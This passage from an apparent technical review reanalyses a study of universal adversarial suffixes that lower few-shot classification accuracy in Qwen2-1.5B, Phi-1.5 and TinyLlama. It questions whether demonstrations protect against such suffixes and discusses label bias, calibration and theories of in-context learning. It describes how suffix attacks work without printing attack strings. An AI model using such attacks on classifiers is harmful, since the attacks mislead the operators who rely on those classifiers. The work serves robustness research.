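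Soor and colleagues do not publish predictions by class, so this remains an inference, though the exact match at every suffix length leaves few other explanations. If it is right, any of the three suffixes switched Phi-1.5 from one constant answer to the other on MRPC when the prompt had no demonstrations, and none did when it had them. This stability does not help an operator, because the classifier could not tell paraphrases from other pairs even before the attack.

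*GLUE* (2018), the benchmark collection that includes MRPC, reports F1 beside accuracy because the classes are unbalanced, but F1 would not have revealed a constant "yes". F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. A constant "yes" on the 4-shot test would get an F1 of about 0.82, which looks respectable. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, would be 0.50 and would expose the constant answer.

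The PIQA result also can't show whether demonstrations protect the model. Phi-1.5 scores 0.48 on this two-option task, which is about chance, so the suffix has no real accuracy to remove. The model's technical report, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), gives a zero-shot accuracy of 0.766 on PIQA, so the prompt or the choice of label words in the attack experiment evidently lowered its accuracy.

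The report's figure for BoolQ is 0.758, compared with 0.69 here. On that task, demonstrations make the drop in accuracy larger for two suffixes and smaller for the third. Averaged over the suffixes, accuracy under attack is about 0.62 without demonstrations and 0.63 with them.

SST-2 is the only task where Phi-1.5 clearly works as a classifier with both zero and four demonstrations and where the drop in accuracy under attack shrinks at every suffix length. With four demonstrations, the average drop falls from 0.29 to 0.23, and attacked accuracy rises from 0.42 to about 0.50. The demonstrations reduced the measured damage, but the attacked classifier was still only about as accurate as guessing, since SST-2 has nearly equal numbers of positive and negative sentences.

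### TinyLlama

| Task on TinyLlama | Clean, no demonstrations | Drop with 4 / 6 / 10 tokens | Clean, four demonstrations | Drop with 4 / 6 / 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.45 | 0.023 / 0.023 / 0.023 | 0.86 | 0.071 / 0.071 / 0.040 |
| RTE | 0.57 | 0.094 / 0.094 / 0.000 | 0.52 | 0.052 / 0.048 / 0.032 |
| MRPC | 0.73 | 0.406 / 0.352 / 0.328 | 0.69 | 0.385 / 0.246 / 0.389 |
| BoolQ | 0.49 | 0.141 / 0.133 / 0.016 | 0.41 | 0.071 / 0.071 / 0.040 |
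| PIQA | 0.55 | 0.031 / 0.031 / 0.078 | 0.48 | 0.028 / 0.016 / 0.012 |

The suffix lowers accuracy less with demonstrations than without them in 9 of the 15 comparisons, and more in the other 6. But attacked accuracy is higher with demonstrations in only 4 comparisons, and 3 of those are on SST-2, where the model was guessing without demonstrations and classified well with them. On the other four tasks, demonstrations lowered clean accuracy by four to eight points, so the suffix had less accuracy to remove. Average attacked accuracy on those four tasks falls from 0.44 without demonstrations to 0.41 with them.

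These smaller drops can mean little, as BoolQ shows. With four demonstrations, the drop from the four-token suffix halves from 14 points to 7, but clean accuracy also falls from 0.49 to 0.41. In *BoolQ* (2019), which introduced the dataset, 62% of the training answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would probably beat TinyLlama's clean accuracy in both settings.

TinyLlama's clean 4-shot accuracy on MRPC is 0.69, the same as Phi-1.5's, so it too probably answered "yes" to nearly everything. The suffixes left Phi-1.5's accuracy unchanged, but the demonstrations failed to protect TinyLlama, whose accuracy fell to 0.31 with four-token suffixes and 0.30 with ten-token ones, about what a constant "no" would score.

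### The conflict over confidence

If accuracy gives so little support, the claim of protection has to rest on CalLogP, which Soor and colleagues define so that a fall means a stronger attack but read the other way round in their discussion. The choice matters a great deal, because the direction of the changes largely reverses when demonstrations are present:

| Model | No demonstrations: rises / falls | Four demonstrations: rises / falls |
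|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 / 1 | 5 / 10 |
| Phi-1.5 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 12 |
| TinyLlama | 12 / 3 | 0 / 15 |
| All | 33 / 12 | 8 / 37 |

Under the paper's definition, the suffixes made the correct label less likely in 37 of 45 tests with demonstrations and in only 12 of 45 without, which would be strong evidence against protection. Under the interpretation in the paper's discussion, the same numbers show that demonstrations neutralise the attack almost everywhere.

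The results on Qwen2-1.5B without demonstrations are a clue to what the column holds, because the suffixes were trained in that setting to make the correct label less likely. If the column really holds changes in CalLogP, training had the opposite effect in 14 of 15 cases. Training would have worked as intended in those 14 cases if the column instead holds changes in the loss, which has the opposite sign.

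*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* uses the same null-prompt calibration with the opposite sign, so a slip of this kind is plausible. It reports a clean score of −8.60 for Qwen2-1.5B on SST-2, while the Gumbel–Softmax paper reports +8.58.

The column heading is probably wrong and the discussion right about the direction, but the clue is not conclusive. The signs in the full training loss, as Soor and colleagues print it, suit a program that minimises the loss, and minimising it would make the correct label more likely. However, they say that training maximises the calibrated part, so the printed formula may contain another error.

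Even if the sign of CalLogP turned out to favour protection, the metric would be weak evidence for it. Its largest changes on Phi-1.5 are on PIQA with four demonstrations, from −1.22 to −1.98. The correct label's probability must therefore have changed by a factor of roughly three to seven, as a geometric mean, yet accuracy changed by less than one point on a task where the model was already guessing. On Qwen2-1.5B, more answers became wrong with demonstrations than without, however CalLogP is interpreted.

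### Older attacks

Soor and colleagues also tested four-token suffixes from three older methods (universal triggers, AutoPrompt and soft prompt tuning) on all three models. They wanted to show that their own method is stronger, but the results are also a useful second test of whether demonstrations protect the models. On Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy dropped by the following amounts without and with demonstrations, where a minus sign marks a rise.

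| Task | Universal trigger | AutoPrompt | Soft prompt | Gumbel–Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.00 → −0.05 | −0.01 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.30 |
| RTE | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| MRPC | 0.03 → 0.41 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.28 → 0.37 |
| BoolQ | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.16 → 0.30 |
| PIQA | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.06 → 0.08 |

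The universal trigger on MRPC lowered accuracy by three points without demonstrations and by 41 with them, a larger drop than the new method caused at the same length. The same trigger made Qwen2-1.5B slightly more accurate on SST-2 with demonstrations, so its effect depended on the task as well as the prompt. On TinyLlama, a universal trigger lowered SST-2 accuracy by one point without demonstrations and by 22 with them. An operator who found a suffix harmless on a zero-shot prompt could not assume that it would stay harmless after adding demonstrations.

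Across all three models, the older suffixes did more damage with demonstrations than without in 34 of 45 comparisons, less in 4 and the same amount in 7. But most of the differences are only a few points, and some may come from a subtraction error.

On MRPC, all three older methods reportedly lower the 4-shot accuracy of both Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama by exactly 0.04. Clean accuracy also differs by 0.04 between zero-shot (0.73) and 4-shot (0.69). On RTE, the reported drops of 0.04 for Phi-1.5 and 0.05 for TinyLlama also equal the differences between zero-shot and 4-shot clean accuracy. Soor and colleagues may have measured these twelve drops from the zero-shot clean accuracy instead of the 4-shot one, in which case the suffixes had no effect on 4-shot accuracy. Excluding these twelve cases, the drop is still larger with four demonstrations than with none in 22 of the remaining 33 comparisons.

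These results undercut the claim that demonstrations protect unseen models, and they do so more directly than anything about the new method. On Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama, the older suffixes appeared to do more damage with demonstrations in 24 of the 30 comparisons, or in 12 of 18 without the doubtful cases. One reason may be that a suffix that has almost no effect with zero demonstrations can hardly have a smaller effect with four. The comparison therefore cannot prove that demonstrations generally make attacks worse, but it gives no sign that they protect the models.

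The failure of an older attack is also weak evidence that a model is robust. Wu and colleagues tested universal triggers on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the average score over nine benchmarks rose by 0.4 points. Their own method, which finds one fixed suffix per model, lowered the average by 40.2 points on the same benchmarks. They did not compare prompts with and without demonstrations, but their results show that a model can withstand one universal attack and still score far lower under another. A small drop in any of these tables may therefore only mean that the search did not find an effective suffix.

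### Sample sizes and duplicated rows

With four demonstrations, the reported changes for the Gumbel–Softmax suffixes fit a test set of 252 items instead of 128. Soor and colleagues may have drawn 256 items and used four as the demonstrations, leaving 252. Either way, the zero-shot and 4-shot results come from test sets of different sizes, so part of any difference between them could be due to which items each set contained.

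The standard error measures how far an accuracy is likely to be off because of the limited sample. For an accuracy p on n items it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For Qwen2-1.5B on SST-2 under the four-token suffix, this gives 0.74 ± 0.04 without demonstrations and 0.46 ± 0.03 with them. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 0.05, so the gap of 0.28 is more than five standard errors. On RTE, the gap of 0.12 under the same suffix is about two and a half standard errors. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

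Errors on the drops are harder to work out because the clean and attacked runs presumably used the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a paired calculation in such cases, based on the change for each item. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the drop is d = (b − c)/n and

standard error of the drop = √( [ (b + c)/n − d² ] / n )

Soor and colleagues publish only the drop, so b and c are unknown, but we can still put limits on the standard error. On SST-2 with the four-token suffix, the drop is 0.126 larger with demonstrations than without. The standard error of that difference ranges from 0.044, if the suffix never corrected a wrong answer, to 0.073, if it corrected every one. The increase is therefore between 1.7 and 2.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming for a single comparison.

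Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. On Phi-1.5 with SST-2, the one task where demonstrations seemed to help a working classifier, the accuracy drop under the four-token suffix was 0.051 smaller with demonstrations, a difference of about one standard error at best. Several of the PIQA differences on Qwen2-1.5B are even smaller. The standard-error formulas also slightly understate uncertainty on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

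The counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the three suffixes for each task share the same test items and probably the same demonstrations. The 14 larger drops out of 15 on Qwen2-1.5B are therefore not independent results. When averaged over suffix length, the drop on that model is larger with four demonstrations than with zero on all five tasks.

Even five may be too many, because the 4-shot accuracy changes for Qwen2-1.5B are identical to three decimals on SST-2 and BoolQ at all three suffix lengths. The accuracy changes for TinyLlama also match, as do two of its three CalLogP changes. Two different datasets are unlikely to produce this by chance, so Soor and colleagues probably copied one row over the other. Nothing in the paper shows which row is the original.

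The error could affect the two results most likely to be quoted, the larger drop with demonstrations on SST-2 for Qwen2-1.5B and the high attacked accuracy on SST-2 for TinyLlama. With both tasks excluded, the drop is larger with demonstrations in 8 of 9 comparisons on Qwen2-1.5B and smaller in 7 of 9 on TinyLlama. The finding on the seen model still holds because RTE and MRPC show it independently. For TinyLlama, however, the exclusion removes the only task with a clear gain in attacked accuracy.

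Soor and colleagues say they repeated the experiments over three trials, but they do not report how much the results varied between trials. The accuracies in their tables correspond to whole numbers of items, which averages of three different results usually would not, so the tables probably show a single trial or three identical ones. A new suffix or another four demonstrations could change individual entries considerably.

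## How demonstrations change a model's preference among labels

Demonstrations clearly change how a suffix acts, although the accuracy figures don't show that they protect classifiers in general. One proposed mechanism is a change in the model's prior preference among labels. Soor and colleagues write that with four demonstrations the models become "less reliant on spurious label priors". Demonstrations show a model which words count as answers and where they belong. If they also weaken its preference for one of those words, a suffix has less bias to exploit.

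### How a label preference helps an attacker

With two labels, the prediction depends only on the log-odds, the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". The model answers "positive" when the log-odds are above zero. We can split them into three parts:

log-odds = b + e + s

Here b is the preference that the prompt creates before the model processes the input, e is the evidence in the input, and s is the shift caused by the suffix. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly separates a bias shared by all inputs from a component that depends on the input, but for diffusion language models.

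Suppose a positive review contributes +1.5 and a negative review −1.5, and a suffix adds −1 to both.

| Preference b | Positive review, before → after attack | Negative review, before → after attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards "negative") | 0.5 → −0.5 | −2.5 → −3.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 → 0.5 | −1.5 → −2.5 | 100% |
| +1 (towards "positive") | 2.5 → 1.5 | −0.5 → −1.5 | 100% |

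The suffix is equally strong in every row, and the classifier makes no mistakes before the attack. Under attack, it fails only when the prompt already biases it towards the attacker's label. Demonstrations that removed this bias would protect the classifier even if they didn't weaken the suffix.

A suffix might instead change how the model reads the review, for example by turning +1.5 into −0.5 and −1.5 into +0.5. With no preference between the labels, the model then gets both reviews wrong. A preference of +1 or −1 corrects one class but leaves the other wrong, so adjusting b is not an effective defence against such a suffix.

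### What demonstrations teach

Much of what a model gains from demonstrations depends little on whether each input is paired with its correct label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 demonstrations, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models.

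Other changes to the demonstrations had larger effects. When the models predicted labels directly from the text, using random English words as labels lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

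*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a 2022 reply, showed that the averages hid large differences between tasks. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of demonstrations with a wrong label. On a hate-speech dataset it fell by 0.8 points, and on a few datasets it rose slightly. Where wrong labels made little difference, the models were usually struggling to do the task at all, so a classifier that ignores misleading demonstrations is not necessarily robust.

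In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) had four instruction-tuned models write answers to nine classification tasks, with and without five demonstrations. Most of the improvement from demonstrations came from answers that had been off the list of labels or oddly worded. Among answers that were already usable, demonstrations corrected some and made a similar number wrong.

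Demonstrations can make every label word far more likely without changing which one is most likely. This improvement matters little for the classifiers that Soor and colleagues attacked, because those classifiers compare only the label words and so never return an answer outside the list.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested Pythia-1B on a task with four animal names as labels. Eight demonstrations with balanced labels raised the probability that the model gave the correct word from below 0.001 to 0.33, but its accuracy went from 80% to 78%. Teaching the model the label words and the format is therefore unlikely to protect such a classifier by itself. Any protection has to come from changing how strongly the model prefers one label over another.

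*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024), which tested ten models on 279 tasks, provides the best evidence that demonstrations weaken label preferences. One of its measures is the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, divided by overall accuracy. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-class task scores 1. The Llama 2 models all averaged at least 0.6 with zero or two demonstrations, and about 0.4 with eight. Adding more demonstrations hardly lowered the score further.

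A score of 0.4 still means a large bias. On a balanced two-class task, it could mean 98% accuracy on one class and 42% on the other. Demonstrations seem to reduce label bias on average, as the explanation requires, but much of the bias remains for an attacker to use.

### Biases that come from the demonstrations

A particular set of demonstrations can push a model towards one label, an effect that an average over many tasks can hide. Zhao and colleagues identified two such biases in GPT-3. Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often in the demonstrations, and recency bias is a preference for labels near the end. Recency bias outweighed majority-label bias in one test on SST-2, where the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "negative" for nearly 90% of a balanced test set when given three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one.

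Reversing the order of just two demonstrations lowered the same model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Majority-label bias also helps explain why a single demonstration can be worse than none, since the model often repeats that demonstration's label.

Zhao and colleagues also describe common-token bias, a preference for words that were frequent in the model's training text. This bias exists even without demonstrations. On DBpedia, where all 14 topics are equally common, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

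Liu studied the extreme case of eight demonstrations that all have the same label. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters correctly classified 0% to 12% of items from the other class, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Putting one correctly labelled demonstration of the other class last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while putting it first had no effect. The tasks were simple, such as telling dogs from cats, with ten test items per class, so the exact percentages may differ in real classifiers.

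The direction of an imbalance can matter as much as its size. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, a two-label classification task with "Yes" and "No" as the label words. The table shows the share of 200 fixed answers from each dataset that the model accepted with different sets of four demonstrations.

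| Labels in the demonstrations | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One Yes, three No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two Yes, two No (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two Yes, two No (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three Yes, one No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human judgement, for comparison | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Demonstrations that leaned towards "Yes" raised acceptance to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but demonstrations that leaned equally towards "No" did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already prefers "Yes", so "No" demonstrations must first cancel that preference. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for balanced sets, where acceptance was already close to the human rate.

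The experiment also used only one set of demonstrations for each imbalance, and the "Yes" set had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single demonstration, sets labelled "Yes" led to acceptance rates 5 and 7 points higher than sets labelled "No". These results support the direction of the effect but suggest that it is smaller than 30 points.

Models can pick up other shortcuts from demonstrations, such as text length. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, chose demonstrations so that one class had short texts and the other long ones. Models then did worse on test items whose length did not match the demonstrations of their class. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to cause this effect.

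The effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew with more. A suffix makes every input longer, so if the longer demonstrations happened to have the label the attacker wants, even a meaningless suffix might help the attack. This risk is probably small with four demonstrations, but it means that adding more may not always be safer.

### Correcting for the preference

Zhao and colleagues divide out the preference that they measured with "N/A", a method called contextual calibration. The operator keeps the demonstrations in both prompts and computes

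calibrated score(y) = P(y | demonstrations, input) / P(y | demonstrations, "N/A")

for each label y. The probabilities are first rescaled so that the labels' shares sum to one.

In the two-demonstration prompt where the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for the input "N/A", "negative" had the other 38.2%. Suppose a review in the same prompt gets 0.58 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative". The calibrated scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10. The prediction changes to "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review.

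With four demonstrations on SST-2, contextual calibration raised the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9%, but that of the 175-billion-parameter model only from 93.6% to 94.3%. Reif and Schwartz later found that the method had little or no benefit for Llama 2 models and made the instruction-tuned versions more biased.

One weakness is that "N/A" looks nothing like a real input. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". The model showed no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets, although the classes were nearly equal in size. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias, a preference that comes from a task's typical vocabulary.

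Their remedy, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. The operator draws as many words as an average input contains, repeats this M times (20 in their tests), and averages the results:

reference(y) = (1/M) Σⱼ P(y | demonstrations, random text j)

Dividing by this reference can change the answer even when "N/A" shows no preference. Suppose a tweet gets 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", and the reference values for those labels are 0.95 and 0.05. Dividing gives 0.95 for "hate" and 2.00 for "neutral", so the answer changes from "hate" to "neutral".

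Adding demonstrations did not remove domain-label bias. On three tweet datasets where this bias was strong, GPT-J's average macro-F1 (the mean of the per-class F1 scores) fell from 56.0 with no demonstrations to 50.8 with eight. Contextual calibration lowered the eight-demonstration score to 48.4, while domain-context calibration raised it to 64.2.

Like adversarial suffixes, the random words in this experiment form no sentence but still push the model towards a label. A prompt can therefore look neutral when the operator tests it with "N/A" even though certain other words would easily push the model towards a label.

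Calibration could in principle help against suffixes, but only indirectly. The reference prompt contains no suffix, so dividing by the label probabilities it produces removes the prompt's bias, b, but leaves the suffix's effect, s. In the log-odds example, removing b is enough to defeat the attack when the prompt leaned towards the attacker's label.

The published suffix experiments don't test this. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* bases its predictions on uncalibrated scores, and Soor and colleagues don't describe any correction to their scores.

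### What a CalLogP near zero means

The claim that demonstrations reduced the prior in these experiments is based on CalLogP. For Qwen2-1.5B on SST-2, the clean value falls from 8.58 with no demonstrations to 0.98 with four. The paper doesn't specify whether the 4-shot null prompt included the demonstrations, and the meaning of the fall depends on this.

If the null score were the same in both settings, it would cancel, and the difference, −7.60, would be the change in the log-probability of the correct label. Since e^7.6 is about 2,000, four demonstrations would have made the correct label about 2,000 times less likely. On the same task, TinyLlama's correct label would have become about 150 times less likely while the model's accuracy nearly doubled.

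This is very hard to believe, because in Liu's measurements label words became hundreds of times more likely after demonstrations. It could happen if the demonstrations spelled the labels in a way the scoring did not count. Otherwise, the null prompt almost certainly contained the demonstrations.

Including the demonstrations when measuring a model's label preference would also be normal practice. Zhao and colleagues did so, and *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) keeps the demonstrations and replaces only the test sentence. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) defines the label prior as the probability of a label given the demonstrations.

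If the null prompt contained the demonstrations, CalLogP would fall steeply even with no change in the preference between labels. The next table uses invented numbers for a balanced set of reviews. In every row, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 when the prompt includes the review.

| Null prompt | P("positive") without a review | P("negative") without a review | Mean CalLogP |
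|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prefix only | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 8.4 |
| With demonstrations, no preference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| With demonstrations, strong preference | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The value in the first row is log 0.90 − log 0.0002, or −0.1 + 8.5, and the value in the second is log 0.90 − log 0.50, or −0.1 + 0.7. It falls from 8.4 to 0.6 only because the label words are rare after a bare prefix and common after demonstrations. In both rows, the null prompt favours neither label and the model is equally confident about the reviews.

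The last row shows that a low value can also occur with a strong preference. If the null prompt split all the probability evenly between two labels, CalLogP could be at most log 1 − log 0.5, or 0.69, because the correct label's probability can't exceed 1. Qwen2-1.5B's value on SST-2 is 0.98, which is above that limit.

To reach 0.98 with balanced classes, the model must have responded to the null prompt either by giving one label at least 83% of the probability or by putting much of it on words that are neither label. The second is plausible, because an answer prefix with no question before it is odd text to complete. The first would mean that the demonstrations had given the model a strong preference for one label, which might also explain why they lowered its clean accuracy on SST-2.

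When the null prompt includes the demonstrations, a value near zero means that adding the input barely raises the average log-probability of the correct label. This would not be a sign of better calibration either, and if it reflects the classifier's quality at all, it is a poor sign.

### What the explanation predicts

If demonstrations protect a classifier by changing its label prior, they should help against suffixes that push every input towards one label, as long as the demonstrations move the model's preference away from that label. They should do little against suffixes that change how the model reads the input. They should make an attack more effective if they favour the attacker's label.

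Experiments support part of the last prediction. Zhao and colleagues, Liu, and Ahmad and colleagues all found that unbalanced demonstrations can push a model towards one label. They did not use adversarial suffixes, so they did not measure whether this bias adds to the effect of an attack.

Soor and colleagues tested suffixes, but they don't report the labels or order of their four demonstrations. If they drew the demonstrations at random, the labels would often have been unbalanced. On a task with two equally common labels, a random set of four is unbalanced 62.5% of the time. About 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a random set of four there would contain at least three "yes" labels about 62% of the time.

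Such a set could explain why Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama both seem to answer "yes" to nearly every MRPC pair when given demonstrations. The suffixes appear to push both models towards "no", so a preference for "yes" should protect them. This fits Phi-1.5, whose accuracy did not change, but TinyLlama lost up to 39 points. TinyLlama's preference may have been weaker or its suffix stronger, and the overall accuracies don't show which.

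Nobody has yet tested whether demonstrations protect better against suffixes that favour one label regardless of the input than against suffixes that change how the model reads the input. Researchers could run each suffix on real inputs and on inputs replaced by "N/A" or random words from the task, with and without demonstrations. A suffix that favours one label regardless of the input should shift the log-odds by a similar amount for real and replaced inputs, and accuracy for each class would show which label it favours. Repeating the attack with the same demonstrations in different orders, and with sets of demonstrations that favour each label, would then show how much of any protection comes from changing the model's label preference.

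## How a model weighs demonstrations against misleading context

Demonstrations could protect a classifier even if they left its label preference unchanged. Each one is evidence about the task, and enough of that evidence might prevent a few odd tokens from diverting the model. The two main mathematical accounts describe the model's use of this evidence as Bayesian inference or as a training step inside the model as it processes the prompt. In both, demonstrations make the model more confident in the rule that links inputs to labels. A suffix can instead change the evidence about one input. Greater confidence in the rule may not undo that damage, and can make it worse.

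### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that most documents follow some hidden pattern, which they call a concept. Biographies, for example, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts text well has to infer which concept a document follows. Given a prompt with demonstrations, it infers the task in the same way, and its prediction is an average over the possible concepts θ:

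P(label | prompt) = Σ_θ P(label | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

The last factor is the weight of each concept. After n demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is its initial relative weight times exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If r is −1, four demonstrations reduce this relative weight to about 2% of its initial value, and eight reduce it to about 0.03%.

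Xie and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations, the model predicts as well as if it had known the task in advance. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes where an unseen state determines each token. The model must match the distribution of that text exactly, and the task must be one of the concepts in it. Ordinary documents rarely string unrelated examples together, so doing this in a prompt creates confusion, and the demonstrations must distinguish the concepts strongly enough to outweigh it.

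The same researchers trained small models on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but the models failed on concepts missing from the training text. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. In some settings, a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, probably because the prompt format was unfamiliar. Four demonstrations therefore don't guarantee better predictions, even on text designed to fit the theory.

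The proof also doesn't show that demonstrations clean up the input. Unlimited demonstrations reveal the right rule, but the model then applies that rule to the whole input, including any suffix. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more examples can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many examples there are. More demonstrations can therefore reduce uncertainty about the rule but not about an ambiguous review, and a suffix can make a clear review ambiguous or misleading.

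### A worked example

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two rules for labelling film reviews. Under the sentiment rule, the label follows the reviewer's opinion. Under the rival rule, the label is unrelated to the text, so "positive" has a probability of 0.5. The log-odds of the sentiment rule start at −2, and each demonstration adds 1. If the sentiment rule holds, the label "positive" has log-odds of +1.5 for a particular positive review.

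Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). If q is the probability of the sentiment rule, then

P("positive") = q × P("positive" | sentiment rule) + (1 − q) × 0.5

With four demonstrations, the log-odds of the sentiment rule are −2 + 4 = 2, so its probability q is 0.88. Under that rule, the review's log-odds of +1.5 give "positive" a probability of 0.82. The model therefore gives "positive" an overall probability of 0.88 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.78.

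An attacker could interfere with either part of this calculation. A distracting suffix makes the prompt look like a different task, and in this example it lowers the log-odds of the sentiment rule by 3. A cue-like suffix resembles criticism of the film and lowers the review's own evidence by 2.5, from +1.5 to −1.

| P("positive") for a positive review | No demonstrations | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
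| No suffix | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Distracting suffix | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Cue-like suffix | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Eight demonstrations almost cancel the effect of the distracting suffix, because that effect is fixed while each demonstration adds evidence for the rule. But they make the cue-like suffix more effective. Without demonstrations, the model gives little weight to the sentiment rule, so neither the review nor the cue-like suffix has much influence, and adding demonstrations increases the influence of both.

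Adding demonstrations can turn a harmless suffix into a harmful one. If the rival rule gave "positive" a probability of 0.6, the cue-like suffix would leave the answer correct with no demonstrations (0.56) but make it wrong with four (0.31). Demonstrations would help against a weaker cue-like suffix. If it subtracted only 1, the review's evidence would still favour "positive", and four demonstrations would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to 0.61. In both cases, demonstrations make the model give the rule more weight, which moves the prediction towards whatever the review and suffix together indicate.

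Amplification of this kind could at best partly explain why suffixes did more damage to Qwen2-1.5B with four demonstrations than with none. If the demonstrations had made the model more confident in the rule, its average accuracy on clean inputs should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell slightly.

### How fast the evidence grows

In real models, each further demonstration adds less than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log-odds of a behaviour after N demonstrations as

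log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the starting preference, γ and α set how quickly evidence accumulates, and a·m is the effect of steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state. The formula was tested mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes/no questions about whether the model would say certain statements. The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations with the answers a particular personality would give. On data not used for fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also worked for a sentiment task with swapped labels.

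The model needed more demonstrations to adopt the personality when steered against it, but with long prompts it adopted the personality almost regardless of the steering. This is good evidence that demonstrations can outweigh a fixed disturbance, though it may take many of them. If α is 0.5, γ is 1 and the starting log-odds are −2, the model reaches even odds after four demonstrations. A disturbance that subtracts another 2 from the starting log-odds raises the number to 16.

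The experiment is more like an attack with a distracting suffix than one with a cue-like suffix, because steering pushed against the general behaviour that the demonstrations taught and left the content of each question unchanged. It still differs from an attack in that attackers choose suffixes for the damage they do, whereas a steering vector has the same effect whatever the input.

Language models are also not strictly Bayesian. If a Bayesian model generates further examples and adds them to its prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. Falck and colleagues found that this failed in some settings for Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Demonstrations with correct labels can even lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* by altering the example inputs and keeping the labels correct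 for the altered text. The log-odds formula is a useful approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that another demonstration will help.

### Demonstrations as a training step

The other account compares demonstrations to training data. In ordinary training, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error. For a linear model that predicts y = Wx, one step on N examples changes the weights by

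ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where η is the step size and the bracket is the error on example i. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that one simplified attention layer can compute the prediction (W + ΔW)x for a new input without changing any of its own weights. They then trained such layers on artificial regression tasks, and the trained layers behaved almost exactly like gradient descent.

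The proof simplifies attention by removing the softmax, the operation that makes attention weights positive and sum to one. This simplified form is called linear attention. The proof also assumes that each token contains a whole example, with its input and label joined. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full models.

If the weights start at zero, the prediction takes an even simpler form. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives it as

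prediction = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

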